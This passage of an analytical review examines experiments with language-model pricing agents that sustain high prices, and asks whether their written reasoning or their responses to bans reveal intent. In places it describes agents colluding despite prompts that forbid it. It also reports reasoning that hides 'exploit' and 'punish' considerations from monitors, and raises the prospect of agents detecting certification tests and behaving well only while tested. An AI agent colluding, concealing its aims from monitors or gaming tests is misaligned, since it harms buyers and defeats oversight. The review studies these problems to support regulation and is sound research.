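| Rule that undercuts the agent's last price by one step | 2 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
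| Bandit regret matching | 2 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Fixed price near the monopoly level | 3 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Exp3 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| PPO | 2 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| UCB | 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Full-information regret matching | 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Bandit regret matching, Exp3 and UCB learn only from the profits earned at prices they have tried. Full-information regret matching also uses the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned.

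In the fixed-price row, the opponent always charged about 1.94 and the agent charged about 1.67 on average, which is almost exactly the most profitable reply. So the agent can find a profitable price cut and will make it when the opponent doesn't respond. Against a copy of itself, which can respond, it stayed near the monopoly price. If it had simply used a default price, it would have charged the same in both cases, so its price depended on how the opponent responded. The agent may have worked out in advance that its copy would retaliate, or it may have tried some cuts and seen its profits fall afterwards.

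Bichler and colleagues also paired the agent with simple rules in the winner-takes-all market, in single runs that show what can happen but not how often. One rule raises its price by 0.013 after a sale and lowers it by the same amount after a round without one. From period 3, the agent charged the same price as this rule. Because a tie counts as a sale, both prices rose together until they reached the ceiling in period 21, and they stayed there.

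The two set their prices at the same time, so the agent could not have done this by copying the rule's last price. It had to go one step above that price every round. It also gave up a good deal of money by matching. At a price of 0.23, matching earned 65, while going one step lower would have earned 117. If the agent foresaw the rule's next price, it gave up that money to keep the rule climbing, which is close to a signal by action. But an agent that also raised its price by a step whenever it made a sale would have produced the same run without forecasting anything.

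The run against the undercutting rule is harder to explain that way. This rule always prices one step below the agent's previous price. Every five periods, the agent jumped back to the ceiling price, sold nothing that period, and then lowered its price ahead of the rule. After a jump, the rule charges 0.347, so the agent can take the whole market at 0.334 and earn 234. Over 86 periods, the agent took 84 percent of the two sellers' combined profit. It repeatedly gave up a period's sales to get a predictable response, which is how price leadership works, although the follower here was a rule with no understanding of the agent's moves.

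Against Exp3, UCB, PPO and a fourth learner, agents with a summarized history earned 71 to 72 percent of the combined profit over 2,000 rounds, with ten runs against each. They did this mostly by charging less than the learner, whose price they couldn't see. Learners of this kind typically need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, so a faster opponent can undercut them while they are still experimenting. The agent with the full record also beat Exp3, earning 63 percent in a single run of 300 rounds.

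The agent did poorly against opponents that make better use of its prices. A full-information learner called coin betting priced one or two steps below the agent and took 71 percent of the profit in a 300-round run. After about 200 rounds, the agent gave up its high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19. Another learner, weighted fictitious play, forecasts the rival's price from recent rounds and picks the best reply. It held the agent to 46 percent of the profit over 100 rounds and about 35 percent in the last 40. Against full-information regret matching, the agent earned most of the profit, but prices were so low that there was little to earn. It once raised its price to the ceiling and kept it there for 45 rounds, but the opponent didn't follow. These opponents could see the agent's price, but they used it to calculate how to win the next round, so a high price only made undercutting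 more attractive.

### A search rule that ignores the rival

Agents with a summarized history turn out to be easy to imitate. Bichler and colleagues built a rule that gives each price on the list a score,

$$S_k = v_k - \beta_{\text{fail}}\,\phi_k - \beta_{\text{loc}}\,(k-m)_+$$

where $k$ is the price's position on the list, $v_k$ is its recent profit, $\phi_k$ measures how often it recently failed to sell, and $m$ is the position of the price the agent has recently used most. The last term is a penalty that applies only to prices above $m$. The rule mostly picks prices with high scores, sometimes tries one up to four steps higher than usual, and gives 55 to 60 percent of the weight to repeating what it has been doing. It contains no estimate of what the rival will do.

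Bichler and colleagues fitted the rule to some runs and substituted it for the agent in others, for 70 games in all. The rule's final price differed from the agent's by 0.020 on average, in a market where prices run from 0.10 to 0.36. The best alternative differed by 0.033, even though it had access to the rival's prices. The researchers added the preference for repetition after noticing that an earlier version undercut too much, so they chose the rule's form partly in response to results they had already seen.

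The rule imitates agents that couldn't see their rival's prices, so it isn't very surprising that it works without including a rival. Still, it shows how little is needed to reproduce a modern language model's pricing under these conditions. Bichler and colleagues think that agents with the full record do something more, but they didn't fit the rule to those agents. In the winner-takes-all market, though, about 94 percent of the notes by agents with the full record discussed the rival, compared with 34 percent of the notes by the agents that the rule imitates.

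### Forcing a price cut in a copied market

An agent can respond to a rival without punishing it. In a single run, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw the full record with one that saw a summary including rival prices. In the last 100 rounds, the second agent matched the ceiling price about two-thirds of the time, undercut it by one step otherwise, and ended up with 66 percent of the profit. The first agent always charged the ceiling price and did not retaliate. The market was almost perfectly monopolized even though nothing stopped a seller from undercutting.

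Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether sellers punish price cuts. They copied a running market, including the agents' notes, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10 percent for one round, and compared the other seller's next price with its price in the original. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that fully matches the cut also charges 1.63. A rival interested only in the next round's profit would cut its price by about 37 percent as much.

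Of nine prompted models or model versions, only GPT-5.2 punished the price cut. Running at high reasoning effort with the set-up of Fish and colleagues, it matched the cut in full, but it did not when Tran and Yu told it that only the current round mattered. This is better evidence of punishment than the earlier work's regressions on past prices, which can find a positive link between a model's price and its rival's previous price even when the model has no reason to punish. Tran and Yu found such a link in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, when they told it to care only about the current round.

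But GPT-5.2's punishment of price cuts did not reliably lead to high prices. Only two of eight sessions reached monopoly-like prices, and average profit was not significantly above the Nash level. This fits Farrell's point that reaching an understanding is harder than enforcing one. An agent that matches every cut and never leads an increase can stay at a low price indefinitely. Tran and Yu report only forced cuts for GPT-5.2, so we don't know whether it would follow an increase as reliably.

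They also trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, against different opponents. Against one that always copied its last price, the model learned to keep its price high. When the researchers paired this model with itself, neither copy reacted to a forced price cut. Another opponent kept undercutting the monopoly price, and the model learned to match its cuts. In the comparison Tran and Yu highlight, both kinds of pair settled on prices of twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit. Their price charts would look the same, but only the pair trained against the undercutting opponent made cheating unprofitable. This result was fragile, since only four of nine training runs produced such a pair.

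A model can also match a price cut without any idea of punishment. When Tran and Yu added a line to the prompt with a reference price of 1.34, most of the trained models opened at 1.34. The rival's last price is also in the prompt, so a model that tends to repeat such numbers will match cuts. Copying alone can't explain GPT-5.2's behavior, because it stopped matching when told to ignore the future.

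### Unequal patience and unequal data

Keppo and colleagues made the two agents different without changing the market. Most agents ran a 32-billion-parameter open model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The prompt told each agent how much to value future profit, with a discount factor of 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for short-sighted ones. Each pair played until the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, or until round 1,000. Each condition had ten runs, or five in a later repetition with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Percentages show how far the average price was above the Nash price of 1.47.

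| Pair | DeepSeek model | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 (+22%) | 2.31 (+57%) |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 (+10%) | 2.00 (+36%) |
| Only one sees the rival's prices | 1.58 (+7%) | 2.09 (+42%) |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 (0%) | 1.05 (−29%) |

With the DeepSeek model, the results follow the theory closely. Future losses can't deter a short-sighted seller, so a patient seller facing one has less reason to keep its own price high. Sellers also can't punish price cuts they don't see.

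In one run, only one of the two agents could see its rival's prices. The other chose 1.60 in round 2, when it had almost no information, and kept that price. It did not respond when the informed agent tried 1.65 in round 7. By round 41, the informed agent was testing 1.55 to win customers, and it eventually settled there. Under the market's formula, the most profitable reply to 1.60 is about 1.53, so the informed agent was pricing almost as if its rival's price were fixed.

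This shows fairly directly that seeing the other seller's prices matters, but Keppo and colleagues did not run pairs in which neither agent could see the other's prices. They attribute the low price to the difference in data, but it might have been enough that one agent couldn't see the other's prices. In the experiment by Bichler and colleagues, neither agent could see the other's prices, and the average index was 0.56, well above the 0.23 that corresponds to a price of 1.58. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models.

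GPT-5-mini's patient pairs charged far more than the monopoly price of 1.92. If both sellers charge 2.31, each earns about 24, barely above the Nash profit of 22.3. At 2.00, each earns about 33, nearly the maximum. Prices were again lower when the agents differed, which Keppo and colleagues read as confirmation, but the sellers would earn much more at those lower prices. The short-sighted pairs were just as far off in the other direction. Against a rival at 1.05, a seller that cares only about the current round should charge about 1.33, which would more than triple its profit. GPT-5-mini seems to have treated patience as an instruction to charge a lot and short-sightedness as an instruction to charge very little.

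### Why Q-learners don't follow

When Keppo and colleagues paired the DeepSeek model with a tabular Q-learner, no run settled within 1,000 rounds. The lower of the two final prices averaged 1.51 (2 percent above the Nash price) when the learner's table was frozen and 1.58 (8 percent above) when it kept learning. The language model's written reasoning described holding its price steady to encourage cooperation. Keppo and colleagues conclude that the model was sending signals the Q-learner could not interpret.

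That is true in a sense, but a simpler explanation covers the results. A frozen table cannot learn, so no signal could have changed how it responds. It does react to the latest prices, but trained Q-learners usually respond to a rival's price increase by cutting their own price, as described earlier.

The learner that kept updating had too little time to learn. It had at most 1,000 rounds in a match, while the learners in Calvano and colleagues' experiment needed about 850,000 to settle. The exploration schedule that Keppo and colleagues report also fades a thousand times faster than Calvano and colleagues' schedule, leaving only about 250 random choices in total. Such a learner could hardly discover that following a price increase is profitable, even if its opponent held a high price throughout.

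Q-learners also do badly with unfamiliar Q-learners. When researchers matched learners from separate training runs, the average price index fell to 0.13. The pairs with a language model scored about 0.07 and 0.24, counting only the lower price. The language model's signals, if it sent any, don't seem to have changed the index much.

An opponent's slow adaptation only partly explains low prices. Full-information regret matching adapts much faster than learners such as Exp3, UCB and PPO, yet it produced the lowest prices of any opponent the agent faced in the two-seller market. Simple rules, which involve no understanding, produced some of the highest. The direction of an opponent's response seems to matter more than its speed or any understanding behind it. A language model agent can keep prices high with an opponent that raises its price when the agent does. It fails with one that undercuts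 a high price and stays low, and it makes little progress in 1,000 rounds with one that hardly changes.

Showing that understanding also matters would require an experiment with two opponents that respond equally fast, only one of which can recognize an invitation. Nobody seems to have run one.

### Three, four and five sellers

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient DeepSeek agents. They compared every price with the Nash price for two sellers. The Nash price falls as sellers are added, so this comparison makes the larger markets look more competitive than they were. The table uses the correct benchmarks for each market, calculated from the demand formula.

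| Sellers | Nash price | Monopoly price | Price reached | Distance from Nash to monopoly | Average rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 73% | 195 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 42% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 26% | Never settled |

Keppo and colleagues put the lift at 36, 11 and 3 percent for three, four and five sellers. Measured against the right benchmarks, it is about 46, 23 and 15 percent. The five-seller figure is also based on the lowest of the five final prices, so the average lift was higher. The test for settling also gets stricter as sellers are added, because all their prices have to stay within 5 percent of each other. Coordination clearly gets harder beyond three sellers but doesn't disappear.

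The three-seller result may be partly luck. The monopoly price in that market is exactly 2.00, which agents might choose because it is a round number. Rescaling the currency, as Fish and colleagues did, would have shown whether the agents were finding the monopoly price or just picking a round number.

Four agents at 1.63 earn more than half of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing. Lee's groups of four Claude or four Gemini agents did somewhat better, so the result doesn't depend on one model. Silent groups of four students at Exeter stayed close to the competitive price.

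Bichler and colleagues ran a market much like the one at Exeter, in which the cheapest seller makes all the sales and all sellers know the most that buyers will pay. In a single run with four Gemini 3 Flash agents, early attempts to raise prices failed, but all four charged the ceiling from round 74 until the run ended at round 300. None of the silent human groups described earlier did anything comparable. A single run with three such agents never stabilized. Its price kept falling toward cost and jumping back up, and it averaged 0.26 over the last 100 rounds. The three markets that combined full-record and summary agents ended at 0.112 to 0.118, close to cost. With one run of each kind, these results are better evidence of how much outcomes can vary than of the effect of group size.

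A newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, gave similarly mixed results in single runs with two sellers. With reasoning off, both agents stayed at the price ceiling and split the profit. With medium reasoning, prices were still high, but one agent took 96 percent of the profit in one run. In another, the agents repeatedly undercut each other and then returned to a high price.

### A larger and a smaller model

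Differences in model size did not lower prices. When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version, the average price was 1.78, almost the same as for two large models, though the pairs took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195.

They describe the larger model as a leader that anchors the price and the smaller one as a follower. In the run they present in detail, the larger model averaged 1.82 over the first 344 rounds and changed its price 48 times, while the smaller one averaged 1.89 and changed its price 83 times. The smaller model's notes from round 21 include a plan to match its rival's last price of 1.85. By the end, the smaller model was charging about 1.80 and the larger one about 1.75.

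The run looks like one seller settling on a price while the other searched around it and came down. It isn't price leadership in the usual sense, because the larger model charged less than its follower for most of the run, and at the final prices it would earn about 34 per round to the smaller one's 30. In Lee's markets, by contrast, the model that held prices up earned the least. A steady price can still help a rival that is looking for something to match, even if the seller didn't intend it as a message.

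### Talk and silence in the same experiment

If agents can already communicate what they need to through prices, letting them talk should add little. Among people, talking makes a large difference. In *How much you talk matters*, Lee and Hoffman (2025) had groups of three people compete for 20 rounds in a game where the lowest bid wins. Every group fell to zero profit in the first ten rounds, when nobody could communicate. In the last ten, players could text the others in their group, some before every round and some only before every second, third, fourth or fifth round. All the groups tried to raise the price, but only those that could text before every round kept it high and moved toward the maximum joint profit.

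Lee has since repeated the experiment with language models and published the data, described in *Bertrand_AI* (Lee, 2026). The dataset covers 240 groups of three sellers in six conditions that differ in how often the sellers can chat. Half the groups combine Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and half use three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each group played 30 rounds, and the agents gave a one-sentence reason for every price. The description dates the runs to spring 2025, before Claude Sonnet 4.6 existed, so the year is probably a mistake. It doesn't report average prices, but the data should allow a check of whether agents that can chat only occasionally keep prices high between conversations, which the people in the original experiment could not do.

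*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied markets where buyers and sellers both name prices. It compared ten sessions in which sellers could message each other with ten in which they could not. Each session had 30 rounds, and the buyers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The average trade price was 90.5 with messages and 87.7 without. Total profit was lower with messages, at 451 compared with 613, but profits varied so much between sessions that this difference could be chance. Messages may have raised prices a little, but there is no sign that they increased the sellers' profits.

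Talk also doesn't guarantee that agents will enforce what they propose. Tran and Yu let traders running Qwen3-8B, a small open model, send one message per round. About four in five messages proposed acting together, but when the researchers forced one trader to stop cooperating, the others did nothing about it. Chat did help the GPT-4 sellers that Wu and colleagues tested. The evidence so far is too uneven to show how close language models come to coordinating as well without talking as they do with it.

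### Markets with human sellers

No published experiment seems to have had language model agents compete with human sellers. The closest is Werner (2025), who mixed people with an older kind of self-learning pricing algorithm. In markets with two sellers, prices stayed the same or rose as algorithms replaced people. With three sellers, algorithms weakened competition only if most firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) works out in theory when collusion among AI agents survives in markets that also include people.

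*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) let human sellers consult a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, and also had several models play the same experiment among themselves. Pairs that actively chatted with the neutral adviser had lower prices on average, but people chose whether to chat, so the advice may not be the cause. When two copies of Llama played each other, they charged less than human pairs without an adviser. Llama was the least collusive of the models tested, but its result shows that two copies of the same model can compete harder than people do, despite any defaults they share.

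## Do written reasons and responses to instructions reveal intent?

A seller that signals by action raises its price to change what its rivals do. Davis and colleagues looked for this intent in human sellers by paying them to forecast their rivals' prices. Language model agents offer two other kinds of evidence, though neither settles as much as it might seem to. Most of these agents write out their reasons before they choose, and an experimenter can tell them not to coordinate and see whether they stop.

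### What makes a written reason faithful

A written explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the model's answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) lists four requirements for the step-by-step reasoning that models write before answering: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Roughly, the written steps must matter to the answer, changing them must change it, and the text must include every important factor and no false ones. The paper doesn't require the text to record every internal computation, and it acknowledges that an incomplete explanation can still be informative.

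In one common test, researchers add a hint about the answer to a question and, if the model's answer shows that it used the hint, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which models' reasoning mentioned using such hints in only 1 to 20 percent of cases. It also cites an evaluation of 12 open models whose faithfulness scores ranged from about 40 to 90 percent and depended more on how developers had trained the model than on its size. Because the scores vary so much, researchers have to check whether the written reasoning matches the behavior for each model and task.

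### Recognizing a cooperator and then exploiting it

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, tracked an agent's beliefs about its opponent through each sentence of its reasoning. The agent ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model of moderate size, and played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other got nothing. The agent saw the last ten rounds and read that each round had a 70 percent chance of being followed by another, though every game lasted 30 rounds.

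The agent played 50 games against each of five simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. Another, called tit for tat, copied the agent's previous move. The last, called grim trigger, defected forever once the agent had defected. The prompt didn't reveal which program the agent faced.

To measure belief, the researchers cut off the agent's reasoning after each sentence, asked which of the five programs it was facing, and read the probability it gave to each answer. They did the same for its next move. These measurements resemble the forecasts that Davis and colleagues bought from their sellers, except that the researchers could take one after every sentence.

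Against the unconditional cooperator, the agent's average belief in the right answer rose from 65 percent in the first ten rounds to 98 percent in the next ten and 100 percent in the last ten. Its probability of defecting rose over the same rounds, from 60 to 92 to 98 percent. In one game, it cooperated for seven rounds, defected in round 8 and never cooperated again.

Defecting is the right choice here because an opponent that always cooperates never punishes it, so each defection earns 5 points instead of 3 without reducing later scores. With a 70 percent chance of each further round, always defecting earns an expected 5/0.3, or about 16.7 points, compared with 10 for always cooperating. The first defection is risky, because an unconditional cooperator behaves exactly like a grim trigger until someone defects. Against a grim trigger, switching to permanent defection earns an expected 7.3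 points. If these are the only two possible opponents, defecting has the higher expected score when the agent thinks there is at least a 29 percent chance that it faces the unconditional cooperator.

The agent read its opponent's moves correctly, and this made it less cooperative. The same happened when Bichler and colleagues matched a Gemini agent with a rival whose price was fixed high, and the agent undercut it. An agent gains from cooperating only if its opponent's behavior depends on its own, so low prices don't show that agents can't read each other.

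Tit for tat does respond to the agent's moves, and against it cooperation is worth 10 points and permanent defection 7.3. The agent did badly here, as its belief in the right answer fell from 56 percent in the first ten rounds to 43 percent in the last ten, and its probability of defecting rose from 55 to 73 percent. This is partly because, after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit for tat looks the same as a program that always defects. The agent could tell them apart by cooperating once. It would lose 1 point in that round, but if the opponent is tit for tat, the agent's expected total would rise from 3.3 points to 7. The agent seldom tried this. A lone price increase works in much the same way.

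More reasoning made the mistake worse. The agent gave cooperation with tit for tat a probability of 71 percent before it wrote anything and 35 percent by the end of its reasoning. In 95 percent of the rounds where its final identification of the opponent was wrong, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in the same text.

The written reasoning had some influence in these games. Shifts in belief tended to come before shifts in the intended move, and deleting certain sentences changed what the model was likely to write later. But the text left things out. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a model's internal activity makes it more likely to write. In 74 percent of rounds, words such as "exploit" appeared in this readout but never in the text. The same was true of "punish", "retaliate" and similar words in 71 percent of rounds.

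These readouts are weak evidence of a plan. A word counts if it ranks among the top 20 candidates, which is a loose standard over a long text, and the punishment words appeared most often against the random program, which never punishes anyone. Still, the readouts are a reason for caution about studies that count words in agents' notes, since an agent may take retaliation into account without ever writing about it. Bichler and colleagues counted mentions of the rival in this way, and Lee counted profit calculations.

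### Similar reasoning at very different prices

Riemer, Tosato and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, asked whether a reader could recognize collusion from a pricing agent's reasoning. They used the familiar two-seller market, with a Nash price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. Most of their agents ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model. The agents kept no notes and reasoned from scratch each round, using the record of prices, sales and profits. Each condition had 20 runs of 300 rounds.

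Every run began with a round of prices within five cents of the Nash price, so at least one seller had to raise its price for prices to become high. In Lee's markets, high prices could have come from agents that opened high and stopped cutting too soon. The paper doesn't report which seller raised its price first or whether doing so cost that seller money. The prompt also gave $2.89 as the most any customer would pay, which may have raised prices.

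The table gives average prices and collusion indexes for the small model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which the researchers ran with medium reasoning effort.

| Instruction | Small model, price | Small model, index | GPT-5.4, price | GPT-5.4, index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | 1.67 | 0.44 | 1.55 | 0.20 |
| The same, and collude | 1.78 | 0.61 | – | – |
| The same, and your behavior is monitored | 1.62 | 0.28 | – | – |
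| The same, and your thoughts are monitored | 1.72 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Maximize profit but avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 | 1.47 | 0.00 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 0.01 | 1.47 | 0.00 |
| Avoid collusion, and penalties could be catastrophic | 1.96 | 0.21 | 1.47 | 0.00 |

When told to avoid collusion, the small model charged more and earned less. Each seller earned 24.4 but would have earned about 33.7 if both had charged 1.90 in every round, so their prices must have differed from each other or swung widely. Buyers paid nearly the monopoly price on average, although the sellers were not coordinating well enough to benefit. Riemer and colleagues think the extra text simply made the model less rational. GPT-5.4 obeyed almost perfectly, but its first-round price was already close to 1.47, so it could comply by keeping its price about the same.

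To separate behavior from text, the researchers then changed the small model from the inside. They replayed ten finished runs from every round to estimate how profitable the following rounds would be. They picked 50 moments that pointed toward high joint profits and 50 that pointed toward competition, and averaged the model's internal activations over the reasoning it had written at each. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $v$, called a steering vector. While the model wrote new reasoning, they added a multiple $m$ of this vector to its activations $h$ at one layer:

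$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + m\,v$$

Other language models then read the reasoning and judged whether the agent was colluding. The table shows the small model's own verdict, as the probability it gave to "yes", and the score from 1 to 10 given by Llama-3.3-70B, the judge whose scores changed most.

| Steering ($m$) | Price | Collusion index | Small model says "colluding" | Llama's collusion score |
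|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 1.49 | 0.01 | 32% | 7.6 |
| 0 | 1.67 | 0.44 | 34% | 6.2 |
| +50 | 1.77 | 0.78 | 34% | 3.2 |

The market went from competitive to highly collusive, but the small model's verdict hardly changed. Across seven judges, the "yes" probabilities had almost no correlation with the steering strength (0.025). Riemer and colleagues conclude that steering changes what the agent does without changing the meaning of what it writes.

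The text must have changed as collusion increased, because Llama's scores fell by more than half and several other judges' scores also declined, even though the judges drew the wrong conclusion from the change. The small model's estimate that the reasoning favored a price increase also rose slightly with steering, from 50 to 54 percent. So the experiment shows that these judges couldn't recognize collusion, but a reader trained on examples might do better. When the prompt told agents to collude, however, the small model's average score for their reasoning rose from 3.4 to 6.4.

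Steering is also an unusual intervention. It shows that a model's text can fail to match its behavior when someone interferes with the model, but not that this happens in ordinary use.

The judges may also have failed because there was no hidden plan to find. If a seller writes that it will match its rival again because doing so has been profitable, that could be a complete and honest account of its reasons, and two such sellers can keep prices high indefinitely. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) argues that monitoring written reasoning cannot detect collusion among pricing agents even when the reasoning is faithful. In its two-seller tests, GPT-5 priced above the Nash level in all 1,500 rounds with one prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in more than 98 percent of rounds with either of two prompts.

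What an agent reads in its own notes still has some effect on the prices it charges. When Fish and colleagues inserted new plans into their agents' notes, the next prices changed. This is compatible with the steering result, since notes can change a price by a few cents while influences the agent never writes down change it more. An agent's stated reasons are best treated as a guess about its behavior and tested by changing the text or the rival's moves.

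### An argument for certifying behavior

Riemer and colleagues argue from their results that regulators should presume that using reasoning agents "implies an intention to collude" and should require firms to show through tests that their agents compete. Antitrust law mostly leaves tacit collusion alone, they say, because people find it hard to sustain without talking, and talking leaves evidence. With reasoning agents, a firm may instruct its agent only to seek profit, or even forbid it to collude, and the agent's reasoning may contain nothing incriminating, yet buyers still pay high prices.

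The proposed certificate would depend on an agent's prices and profits in test markets that are kept off the public internet and changed often. Low profits alone would not be enough to pass. The agent would also have to price near the Nash level, so the small model with the ban, which charged high prices and earned little, would fail. The agent would face copies of itself and opponents known to collude or compete. Adding instructions or retraining the model would void the certificate. There is some hope that agents could pass, since the strongest competitive steering in the paper brought prices to 1.49 and similar steering worked on several Qwen3 models.

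An agent might detect that it is being tested and price competitively only during the test. Riemer and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests, and suggest examining the model's activations for signs that it has detected the test.

They also consider the objection that the rule would hold software to a stricter standard than human sellers, who may lawfully follow a rival's price. They answer that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people seldom manage it and courts can't prove it, and that the first reason no longer holds for AI agents. The evidence that people seldom manage it is stronger for markets with four sellers than for markets with two, where people often collude partially without talking.

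The case for testing behavior is stronger than the claim that reasoning agents are predisposed to collude. That claim rests mainly on one 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-5.4's modest extra profit disappeared after one sentence was added to the prompt. Testing is justified if prices vary greatly with the model and prompt and nobody can reliably predict them from the text, even if agents have no predisposition to collude. Testing also avoids the question of intent, which suits a regulator concerned with harm to buyers but doesn't help determine whether the agents were signaling.

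### Bans, warnings and fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared a written ban with enforcement. They used Lin and colleagues' game, in which two firms can earn more by dividing two products between them. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs. The researchers ran the game 90 times under each set of rules and graded each run from 0 (no more specialization or concentration than in the Nash equilibrium) to 4 (severe market division).

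With no rules, the average grade was 3.10 and half the runs were severe. Lin and colleagues' prompt hints that making none of a product may pay off. The published prompt template doesn't include this hint, so the hint isn't necessary for market division.

The ban prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices, and included a warning that someone might be monitoring the firms. The average grade barely changed, at 3.02, but the models differed. Grok pairs improved from 3.20 to 2.40, Gemini pairs hardly changed, and GPT-5 Mini pairs got worse, from 2.93 to 3.60.

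Under enforcement, a program watched output and responded to signs of market division with warnings, then fines, then suspension from the market. The average grade fell to 1.82 and only 6 percent of runs were severe. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the idea with a simple condition,

$$pS \geq \Delta\pi$$

where $p$ is the chance that market division triggers a sanction, $S$ is the loss from that sanction, and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from dividing the market. A perfect split earns each firm $1,800 a round, of which $356 is extra profit. The lowest fine takes 35 percent of profit, or $630. Counting only that fine, market division stops paying once the chance of a sanction reaches about 57 percent. The highest fine takes everything, and then a 20 percent chance is enough.

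Each round, the program also told agents how to regain good standing, including by making more of both products. The improvement may therefore come partly from clearer and more frequent instructions. An experiment with the same notices but no fines would separate the effect of the instructions from that of the fines.

Small fines seem to have little effect on collusion. Riemer and colleagues had another language model impose fines on their sellers, which were small language models, and told it to intervene as little as possible. The fines took about 4 percent of profit, and the collusion index fell from 0.44 to 0.39, a change well within the range of chance.

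Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested milder measures on DeepSeek-V3.1 in the two-seller market, using the profit prompt and the sales prompt from Fish and colleagues. One treatment warned the agents that a regulator was monitoring the market and might penalize sustained high prices, but it didn't forbid anything. Another secretly deducted a penalty that grew when prices stayed above the Nash level, so the agents saw only lower profits. The last added a third seller that charged random prices near 1.47. The index here uses prices, and each cell covers seven runs.

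| Change | Profit prompt, price | Profit prompt, index | Sales prompt, price | Sales prompt, index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 1.40 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 1.45 | −0.04 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 0.08 | 1.43 | −0.09 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 1.29 | −0.57 |

As in the market-division experiment, changing the payoffs worked better than changing the prompt alone, though seven runs per cell is a small sample. The third seller had the largest effect, but it also added ordinary competition, which lowered the Nash price for the two agents to 1.39.

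In the hidden-penalty treatment, Garra searched the agents' plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. When the agents wrote about penalties, they usually meant losing customers to a cheaper rival. They still behaved much as if they were obeying the hidden rule. With the profit prompt, they also wrote about stable coordination at around $1.47, which is the competitive price, so a reader looking for cooperative language would have suspected them just as their prices became competitive.

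### What obedience says about intent

An agent that lowers its price after a ban on collusion was able to charge less, but the drop doesn't show that its earlier price was strategic, because an instruction can override a habit as easily as a strategy. An agent that opens at 2.50 by default may well open lower if told to compete. When Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5-mini pairs not to collude, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. A seller that had knowingly colluded and now wanted to compete would have stopped near the Nash price of 1.47. These agents seem to have taken the ban as an instruction to charge very little.

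Disobedience is just as hard to interpret. It is evidence of intent only if the agent understood the ban, knew how to comply and carried on for profit. The small DeepSeek model doesn't fit this description, because it raised its prices and lost money. The agents in the market-division game fit it better, because they kept doing something profitable despite an explicit ban in their prompt. But they also had instructions to maximize long-run profit, and a firm can concentrate on its cheaper product without considering how its rival will respond.

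A ban on collusion in the prompt is some evidence of what the firm intends, but weaker evidence of what the agent intends, since the agent may keep prices high anyway. A firm that asks only for profit may also get high prices without having wanted its agent to coordinate with anyone.

An instruction is better evidence of intent when it changes only one possible reason for a move. GPT-5.2 stopped matching a rival's price cut when Tran and Yu told it that only the current round mattered. This is much stronger evidence that it was responding out of concern for later rounds than a general ban could provide. An experimenter could test for signaling by telling an agent that its rival will never see its price. An agent that had been raising its price to send a message should then stop, while one that was exploring or following a habit should continue. None of the experiments with bans and warnings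 included that instruction.
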